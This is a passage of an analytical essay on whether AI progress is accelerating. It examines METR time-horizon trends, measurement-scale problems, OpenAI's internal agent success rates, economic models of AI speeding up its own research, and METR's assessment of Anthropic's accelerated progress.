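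Moss also argues that METR's horizons at 80% reliability are about ten times too long for a randomly chosen task, because the hardest tasks of a given length pull down the average success rate. METR researchers disagreed, and one of them had built a similar Bayesian model that gave 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. The dispute is about the length of the horizons, not their growth rate, but its effect on a forecast depends on the curve. Under Moss's stricter definition, the one-month horizon at 80% reliability arrives 20 months later on the straight line but 11 months later on the quadratic, because the quadratic's doubling times get shorter.

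### Testing directly for a rising rate

An analyst could also look for a rising growth rate without comparing whole curves. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes a test based on the third derivative of capability. The first derivative is the speed of improvement, the second is the acceleration, and the third, which he calls the jolt, is the rate at which the acceleration changes. He treats a sustained positive jolt as evidence of superexponential growth.

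A positive jolt cannot separate the two cases, because ordinary exponential growth has one as well. If C = exp(gt), the third derivative is g³·exp(gt), which is positive whenever g is. Even C = t³, whose growth rate falls over time, has a positive third derivative. Orban acknowledges that a positive jolt does not guarantee shrinking doubling times. He also defines a version without units,

J = (C‴ × C)/(C′ × C″)

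which equals 1 for every constant exponential. A value reliably above 1 would be more informative than a positive jolt.

A third derivative would be hard to measure. The simplest estimate combines four successive measurements, and if each has an independent error of the same size, the estimate's error is 4.5 times as large. Testing whether the logarithm of capability bends upwards needs only a second derivative, which can be estimated from three measurements and multiplies the error by 2.4. The quadratic that Epoch AI and Moss fitted tests for this bend using all the data at once.

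Orban tested his detection method only on simulated series. At low noise, it found 95% of the true jolts and raised false alarms in 5% of the other cases. At high noise, the figures were 85% and 15%. If one series in five truly had a jolt, about four in ten alarms at the higher noise level would be false. He describes the test as preparation for future work on real data.

### From the best past fit to the next few years

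Even with good evidence against a single constant growth rate since 2023, forecasters need a reason to expect the rate to change or stay the same before they can predict which curve future progress will follow.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which estimated tenfold growth a year, expected growth to fall back towards the older rate of about threefold a year in 2026 or 2027. It attributed much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which used little computing power at first. Developers could expand it very quickly while it was a small part of their spending, but not once it became a large part. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no such slowdown yet, though the forecast also covers 2027.

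One argument for faster growth is that the horizon would have to become infinite if AI systems could do everything people can. METR (2026) accepts this argument in a January note on the limitations of its measure, but adds that forecasts are very sensitive to how sharply the curve would bend, and that there is little data on this.

Astral Codex Ten suggests a rule for people who have no trusted model of the process: expect a trend to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the trend began in 2019 and is seven years old, the chance that it ends within two more years is

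1 − 7/(7 + 2) = 22%

This calculation assumes the trend has a median remaining life of seven years and uses a Pareto distribution, in which very long lives are fairly common. The result depends on when the trend began. The essay counts from the last time the trend changed shape, which Epoch AI's results put in 2024. Counted from then, the trend would be two years old and have a 50% chance of ending within another two years.

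## Whether the measuring scale can create or hide a change of rate

The evidence that AI progress sped up around 2024 comes mainly from the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon. Neither is a physical quantity like the number of transistors on a chip. Stretching one part of such a scale more than another can make constant growth look like acceleration, or hide a real acceleration.

### The same models on three scales

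Suppose a developer releases one model a year, with time horizons of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. Let d be the number of doublings above one minute. The table compares d with two other scales that also run from 0 to 8.

| Year | Time horizon | d | d²/8 | √(8d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 minutes | 2 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 16 minutes | 4 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 64 minutes | 6 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
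| 4 | 256 minutes | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The models rank in the same order on all three scales. The yearly gain is constant at 2 points when measured in doublings, rises from 0.5 to 3.5 points on the squared scale, and falls from 4.0 to 1.1 points on the square-root scale.

The same method works on any series that keeps rising. Replacing a measure y with F(y) multiplies its rate of change at each moment by F′(y), which is how much the new scale stretches at that level. A scale that labels each level with the date the series reached it turns the series into a straight line.

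The choice of scale affects a forecast when the forecaster assumes that the latest rate will continue. If the latest yearly gain continues, the series reaches a target of 4,096 minutes, or 12 doublings, in 2.0 years on the scale of doublings, 2.9 years on the squared scale and 1.7 years on the square-root scale. The dates differ because a rate that is constant on one scale changes on the others. Converting the whole projected curve from one scale to another would leave the date the same.

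### Does capability have a natural unit?

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure can settle whether AI capability is accelerating. Claims about acceleration need an interval scale, on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. Calling a model "ten times better" also requires a true zero, which Kelvin has but Celsius lacks. Test scores usually support only a ranking. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but not 50% better.

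The ECI has equal intervals only because of the formula behind it. With the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, if α is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis notes that other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores just as well and would give different intervals. He considers this a fairly minor problem because the choice of curve affects the gaps between individual models more than the overall trend.

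Lewis's more serious worry is that benchmark designers aim their tests at current and near-future models. If newer benchmarks separated models over ever narrower ranges of ability, progress could stall while scores kept rising steadily. Epoch AI's method adjusts for how sharply each benchmark separates models, but the adjustment assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. Lewis therefore suggests that the acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon could come from a shared flaw in measurement.

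METR had chosen its original tasks by March 2025, so later changes in benchmark design can't explain why models released afterwards show faster growth on them. This is only a partial check, because developers may have trained their models on similar tasks, which could distort the results across all of them.

The main argument for the time horizon is that its unit, human working time, is meaningful in itself. Cotra considers the time horizon the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. An hour of a programmer's work is the same unit in 2019 and 2026, and someone who wants to know when AI systems will complete month-long software projects is already asking about time. For that question, it doesn't matter whether a model with a two-hour horizon is "twice as capable" as one with a one-hour horizon.

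The number of hours is also not a direct measure of capability. Lewis notes that on a scale of plain hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would represent a larger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, because it raised the horizon from 5.3 hours to about 12. He also finds that the horizon is roughly 10 raised to a multiple of a model's total score on METR's tasks. Exponential growth in hours therefore corresponds to linear growth in the score.

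Forecasts that measure tasks by how long they take humans have this problem too. Extending a trend in doublings assumes that going from 40-hour tasks to 80-hour tasks is about as hard for AI developers as going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks. Researchers can use METR's data to test that assumption over the range of tasks measured so far.

### Where longer tasks are barely harder

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that the difficulty of a task for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced it with

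ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, a is the system's ability and b sets how quickly success falls with difficulty. The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR's version sets f(x) = x. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never fall. METR had already noted that a curve of this kind would be better. It had tried fitting one to each system separately, which did not improve predictions, whereas Nguyen and Fithian fitted a single curve for all 26.

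They also built a fuller model that lets individual tasks and families of related tasks be harder or easier than expected for their length. To test both models, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both models did better than the straight-line formula on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

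The fitted curve is mostly close to a straight line, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take a few minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

This flat stretch could create a false speed-up. Going from 2 minutes to 30 takes 3.9 doublings. Suppose those doublings together require only as much extra ability as one doubling elsewhere, and that ability rises steadily, by enough for two ordinary doublings a year. The horizon then doubles every six months until it reaches 2 minutes, rises to 30 minutes over the next six months, and goes back to doubling every six months. A trend line fitted to the two years after the horizon reached 2 minutes would show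 about 3.5 doublings a year instead of 2. METR's leading models crossed this range during 2023 and 2024, when the trend appeared to bend.

However, METR's published figures probably don't contain such a jump. Its formula cannot bend to follow the flat stretch, so it places each system on a straight scale using results from tasks of every length. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their own estimates of ability, they matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. Even if all the remaining difference came from a single bend halfway along the series, the slope would be only about 30% steeper on one side than on the other, too little to explain a speed-up that is close to twofold. METR's plot is a good record of ability on these tasks, although its values between 2 and 30 minutes are poor estimates of human time.

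Growth has also stayed fast above the flat stretch. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.3 hours with Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. The horizon doubled every 3.7 months on average, and the whole rise was within the range where difficulty rises normally with the logarithm of time.

The flat stretch does make comparisons that start from GPT-4o less reliable, because GPT-4o's horizon of about 5 minutes falls there, and a small error in estimated ability produces a large error in time. If the true horizon were 10 minutes, the average doubling time from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 would be 3.4 months instead of 2.9.

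Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight relation to continue for tasks longer than those in their data, which take people up to about 30 hours. If ability kept growing at the same rate, the horizon would grow faster over another flat stretch and more slowly over a steep one. Human time may also predict difficulty poorly in other kinds of work. They cite METR's own finding of a weak relation for video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

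### Errors that cancel and errors that grow

The human times themselves are uncertain. For 29% of its tasks, METR had no valid measurement and relied on an expert's figure. In a reanalysis from 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Intervals for horizons become 14% wider |
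| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Shift all times by the typical difference between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling times change by less than 10% |

The doubling time changes so little because a constant error cancels when an analyst calculates a growth rate. If METR's times are all too long by a factor c, the measured horizon is c·h, and

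ln(c·h) = ln c + ln h

The error moves the whole line up by ln c without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length changes the measured growth rate. Suppose the true horizon is h and the measured horizon is c·h^(1 + k), where c is a constant and k describes how the error grows. The logarithm of the measured horizon is ln c + (1 + k)·ln h, so the measured growth rate is 1 + k times the true one.

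This could happen if METR assigned more skilled people to harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data. Suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks, but an ordinary professional would need twice the measured time for eight-hour tasks. True time would then grow as measured time to the power 1.11. The true growth rate would be 11% higher than the measured one, and a measured doubling time of 110 days would really be 99 days.

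Experts who overestimate the length of long tasks would cause the opposite error. This error could be substantial, because METR relied on estimates for most of its longest tasks. The measured horizon rose from 30 minutes to 40 hours, which is 6.3 doublings at 3.6 months each. Starting from the same 30 minutes, doubling every seven months would have brought it to under 5 hours in the same time. For this error to explain the whole speed-up, the longest tasks would therefore have to be about eight times shorter than METR thinks. An error that large is conceivable, but it would have to apply almost entirely to long tasks.

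### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are unlike real work, a problem that correcting the timings would not fix. Company records provide a way to check. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported how often AI agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes, grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and excluded uncertain results. Success rates generally rose from January to July. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

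In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* gave figures for tasks completed without intervention. The top half of the table shows OpenAI's success rates, taken from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The bottom half applies METR's logistic formula to those rates, treating every task in a range as having the range's midpoint length on a log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

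| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon in October is about one-eighteenth of the roughly 40 hours that GPT-6 Astra reached on METR's tasks, but its growth rate is much closer to METR's. The horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, which is 1.4 doublings, or one every five months. If success fell off equally steeply with task length in both months, the doubling time would be about 3.5 months.

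The 80% horizon hardly changed because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. This part of the calculation is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the table.

OpenAI's tasks also changed during the period, so the improvement may partly reflect better choices about what to delegate. The effect could be large, because success varies widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If those were the only two kinds of task and the share of checks rose from 20% to 50%, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. The September report found that the use of agents to monitor runs increased notably between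 January and August. It also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate.

### Are real horizons much shorter?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the internal data from OpenAI and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do. Because benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can score, he says, they favour clear-cut problems over the messiness of real work. He compares horizons at 80% success:

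| Estimate of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores converted to METR hours, same models | 33 times longer | 41 times longer |
| ECI scores converted to METR hours, best model on 1 September | 133 times longer | 177 times longer |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times longer | 114 times longer |

The best model's estimated horizon was 26.7 hours, which puts the real figure at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied, so the gap is widening.

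One of three objections Naam answers in an addendum is that the ECI may not be the right measure. His benchmark figures are converted from ECI scores, not measured directly by METR. If 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons, as Kwa and colleagues found, 26.7 hours at 80% would correspond to about 130 hours at 50%, more than three times GPT-6 Astra's result. The conversion may be off by less than that, because METR found that other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. Together these changes could cut the ratio from five to less than two. Even an error of about threefold would explain only a small part of a 133-fold gap.

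Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This would affect the comparison with the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare the same models. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing equally detailed data on its own use of AI.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes request things that no one could do, or describe them too vaguely for anyone to succeed. Suppose 15% of requests are like this. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed on 94% of the feasible ones. If success falls with task length as steeply as Kwa and colleagues found, this divides the 80% horizon by five but the 50% horizon by only 1.5. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

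The human times may also mean different things. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while an estimate of how long an OpenAI researcher would take may assume someone who knows the company's code. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A gap of that size and a fivefold effect from impossible tasks could together explain the whole 33-fold difference. Naam would still be right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean a researcher can hand over several hours of ordinary work and expect it to succeed 80% of the time.

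His claim about slower growth matters more to whether the rate is constant, since a fixed gap between benchmarks and real work would leave the rate unchanged. The gap could plausibly widen. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work that a computer can't check, such as choosing a research direction. Benchmarks that a computer can score may therefore improve faster than the rest of a researcher's job.

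Four months of data at 80% success are weak evidence that this has happened. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon should have grown about 2.2-fold from June to October. If the share of impossible requests had risen from 10% to 15% over the same months, perhaps because researchers were trying more ambitious tasks, that alone would have cut the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.2 and hidden all the growth. To measure the growth rate, OpenAI would have to give the same sample of real research tasks to each new model.

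## Whether AI is raising the rate of its own progress

AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems, unlike the technologies in the hindcasts. Economists have a standard equation for how this feedback affects a growth rate. In November 2026, METR published the closest look so far at one developer's internal data.

### The feedback equation

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and let R be research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In terms of growth rates, it is

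growth rate of A = k·R^a·A^(−b)

where k sets the overall pace, a measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and b measures how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises. If effort stays constant, growth keeps slowing down. If effort grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles where the two forces cancel out:

growth rate of A = r·n, with r = a/b

This r has the same role as the r in Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which compute was the only research input. In this model, a constant exponential rate of progress requires inputs that keep growing, as they did in chip research.

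Suppose AI tools quadruple research effort and then never improve. If efficiency normally triples every year and a and b are both 0.5, the growth rate of efficiency doubles at first. But researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so growth falls to 1.4 times its normal rate after one year and 1.2 times after two. Growth eventually returns to its normal rate, with efficiency four times as high as it would have been, a lead of about 15 months.

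The result is different if the tools improve along with the algorithms. Let N stand for the inputs that come from outside the loop, such as human researchers and chips, and let f be the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. Then R = N·A^f, and

growth rate of A = k·N^a·A^(af − b)

What happens next depends on the product r·f:

| Strength of the loop | N stays fixed | N grows at a constant rate n |
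|---|---|---|
| r·f below 1 | Growth slows down | Growth settles at a constant rate, r·n/(1 − r·f) |
| r·f equal to 1 | Growth stays constant | The growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| r·f above 1 | Growth keeps accelerating | Growth accelerates sooner |

Cunningham and colleagues call the bottom row self-sustaining acceleration, because it continues even if nobody adds researchers or chips. With those inputs fixed, constant exponential growth requires r·f to be exactly 1.

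A loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still raise the growth rate substantially. If r·f is 0.5 and the outside inputs keep growing, progress eventually becomes twice as fast as it would be without the loop, then stays at that pace. A measured doubling of the pace is therefore consistent with either a new constant rate or continuing acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strongly AI progress speeds itself up, measuring capability with the ECI. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers implied a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At 15 points a year, a 15% gain per point compounds to an 8-fold rise in research productivity each year, compared with 3.6-fold for a 9% gain.

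If 9% is 60% of the threshold, the formula in the table gives an eventual pace 2.5 times as fast as without the loop, though reaching it would take years. Cunningham and colleagues add that the return has been rising lately, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In a July note on the work, METR (2026) describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft.

The value of f could also jump if AI systems became able to do a researcher's whole job. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that developers could soon afterwards run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

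### How scarce experiments weaken the loop

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take compute. A common way to combine research labour L with experiment compute E is

R = L^w·E^(1−w)

where w is the weight on labour. Kwa (2026), in a METR note from July, cites Greenblatt's suggestion that w could be 0.55. Ten times as much labour then gives only about 3.5 times as much research effort. A loop that works only through labour is 55% as strong as it would be if researchers needed no compute.

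That formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. If it can't, the limit is stricter. One example is

R = 2/(1/L + 1/E)

with L and E both starting at 1. Ten times as much labour then gives 1.8 times as much effort, and even unlimited labour can only double it. As labour outgrows experiments, f falls towards zero and the loop stops working until developers buy more chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an attempt to estimate how well labour can replace experiment compute was inconclusive.

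Research can also stall because AI helps with only part of it. Suppose a training run has two necessary stages that each use half the compute. If AI systems cut the compute for one stage to almost nothing but cannot improve the other, overall efficiency doubles and then stops rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where researchers can check results easily, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

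Revenue creates another feedback loop, because more capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. This could ease the shortage of experiments, but data centres take years to build, so the effect is slower than that of a software feedback loop.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment. They saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not try those models.

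The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline by using the day each became available to most Anthropic employees. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier fitted a slope of about 13.6 points a year to its leading models, and 1.9 times that is roughly 26.

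The interval leaves out most of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is an example of Lewis's objection about measuring scales.

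When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. These explanations have opposite implications, because early scores that were too low would exaggerate Anthropic's later acceleration.

METR's broader conclusions rest partly on judgement:

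| Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|
| AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast | Calculation from benchmark scores |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Confident conclusion from internal data |
| Capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast | Judgement of most of the team, using redacted evidence as well as scores |
| About 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI | Guess, with substantial uncertainty |
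| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | Judgement, with the details of bottlenecks redacted |

METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. News reports made the finding sound broader. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers tasks with clear specifications.

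The conclusion about compute removes one explanation that doesn't involve a feedback loop, but others remain. METR judged that factors besides AI probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI assistance had led them to try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

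People still directed the most important work. METR found that AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the central parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. Most of AI's effect so far therefore comes from making human researchers faster.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, saying the material could help other developers go faster. Publishing it might not have settled the matter, since METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. But outsiders can't check the 80% figure, which is the number that connects the faster progress to the feedback loop.

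Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said in its public Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it wrote that the acceleration might plausibly have passed 2 overall, and METR calculated that one indicator there implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

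### Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour speed-up

Doubling the overall pace of progress would require speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Cotra's calculation begins with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows no faster than before, the whole speed-up must come from algorithmic efficiency. She estimates that algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

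Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight (w = 0.5 in the formula above). If experiment compute keeps growing at the same rate, labour must rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4- to 9-fold.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, each researcher would need enough help to do everything about ten times faster, though she says much more or much less is plausible. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because teams have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence.

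The first step can be written as

algorithmic speed-up = 1 + s(1 + q)

where s is the increase in overall pace that AI causes (1 for a doubling) and q is the growth rate of compute divided by the normal growth rate of algorithms. If compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithms 3.5-fold, q is 1.1. The table applies this to METR's estimates, before any adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace | Share of the increase due to AI | Algorithmic speed-up | Labour speed-up, w = 0.5 | Labour speed-up, w = 0.55 |
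|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 80% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 times | 80% | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 2.0 times | 100% | 3.1 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| 3.0 times | 80% | 4.4 | 19 | 15 |

The estimated labour speed-up depends much less on the exact weight given to labour than on the overall pace of progress. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate implies labour speed-ups from about 2-fold to 19-fold, so tenfold is one value within a wide range.

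The adjustment for harder ideas is also uncertain and can be much larger than Cotra's. In the third row, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as normal. If r is 1 and progress responds in proportion to research effort, holding that pace for six months requires a nearly sevenfold rise in labour on top of normal growth, bringing the total to about 42-fold. If r is 2, the total is about 16-fold. If algorithms improve only twice as fast as normal, the bottom of Cotra's range, the total is 14-fold when r is 1 and 7.5-fold when r is 2.

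Nobody reports a speed-up close to 42-fold. If the equation and these values are roughly right, AI can't have been responsible for most of a doubling for very long. This agrees with METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025. Progress may also have become easier for a while, for instance because reinforcement learning made possible many improvements that took few resources.

Cotra compares her tenfold estimate with reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12-fold on average. The figure comes from emoji polls on Slack, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. In a May survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI had made them 3 times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. If the 12-fold figure overstates value by the same proportion, the gain in value would be 5.6- to 8-fold. Self-reports can also be wrong about the direction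 of the effect. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about the same amount.

Code output gives a more objective check. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. With the same kind of formula as for labour and compute, research output per person rises by

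8^0.5 = 2.8

Other assumptions about how well coding can replace the rest of the job barely change this result. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range is 2.3 to 2.7, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. That estimate would be lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, and a rough correction for this gives about 2.

By the same formula, a tenfold speed-up from coding alone would require 100 times as much code, so AI would also have to help substantially with the rest of the job. Kwa's figure is for the spring, and code output per person had already risen from 2.5 to 8 times the old level since the end of 2025. The speed-up in October was therefore probably higher than 2.5, but the code data do not show that it had reached ten.

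### Nearer automation and a stronger loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes two conclusions that people drew from METR's findings. He considers the first, that AI systems will soon be able to do all AI research, strongly supported because AI is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He finds only moderate support for the second, that progress would keep accelerating after that point even without more compute.

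How soon AI automates research depends on how capable it already is and how fast it is improving, while continued acceleration depends on whether r·f exceeds 1. If r·f were 0.6, full automation could still arrive early, but by the formula above it would not by itself make growth accelerate indefinitely. Davidson expects progress to become two to three times faster after full automation, even if the acceleration then stops.

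He breaks the loop into stages. In the first, a higher ECI gives developers more research labour, and he thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests a smaller effect. If Anthropic's labour speed-up had risen from nothing to tenfold during a year in which its index gained 26 points, each point would have added about 9% to research labour, which is below the 15% threshold for a self-sustaining loop. Allowing for scarce experiments would lower the figure further. However, the threshold is too uncertain to rule out such a loop.

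At the next stage, extra labour has to increase total research effort despite the limited supply of experiments. Davidson argues that a roughly twofold speed-up without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Under the stricter formula above, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, which is too little to explain the 2.5-fold algorithmic speed-up in the table. His argument works only if most of the speed-up came from labour. Compute could also still become a limit at a higher speed, which he always thought more plausible. Progress may also be limited because some algorithmic improvements work only in larger training runs, as the Transformer's growing advantage suggests.

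The last stage is how much ECI developers gain from more research effort. Davidson thinks this gain is slightly larger than he had assumed, because reinforcement learning made progress easier. He argues that people who doubt that AI caused the faster progress should raise their estimate of this gain by more. That doesn't quite follow, because a new method can raise k, the overall pace, without changing r. Progress then speeds up until researchers have used up the method's easier gains, but the feedback loop is no stronger.

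### Sceptical readings

Judging by released models alone, Anthropic's acceleration could be a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic placed that model about 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the same line. A single 5.8-point jump in the middle of a year would raise the slope fitted to that year from 13.6 to about 22 points per year, or 1.6 times the old rate. An unusually large model, a possibility Todd raised, would explain such a jump.

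Newer unreleased models weaken the explanation that progress made a single jump. After such a jump, later models should return to the old slope at a higher level, and the measured acceleration should shrink as they accumulate. Mowshowitz reports that adding the newer models instead raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The comparison period could also be misleading, because Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025. If its normal rate was 20% higher than in that period, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.6. The highest score on the public ECI kept rising at about 15 points a year. If the two indices have similar units, Anthropic could only have gained 26 points in a year by starting well behind the leader or by having unreleased models far ahead of its public ones. A company catching up can adopt methods others have already found, so its growth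 is a poor guide to how fast the whole field can advance.

The gains also may not extend beyond tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence involves such tasks. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

The feedback loop could operate even if the gains were narrow. In one version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, only skills useful for improving algorithms feed back into progress. These skills could improve at an accelerating rate while abilities that matter elsewhere in the economy improved slowly. But some research decisions, such as which direction to pursue, are hard to check. If AI systems stay weak at these decisions, faster coding and testing would speed up progress only temporarily.

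The measurement also covers only about one year. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, Anthropic's extra gain of 12 points is about 2.4 doublings. If progress follows a random walk with yearly shocks of half a doubling, the gain is nearly four standard errors above the prediction from the previous 19 months, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the shocks are 1.3 doublings a year, as the extrapolation from past technologies suggested, the gain is only about 1.5 standard errors above the prediction. With the all-developer ratio of 1.4, it would be less than two standard errors above even with the smaller shocks.

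Another year of scores would show whether the faster pace lasts, but not what caused it. To help identify the cause, Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI models for research.

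## How published forecasts handle an uncertain growth rate, and how they have fared

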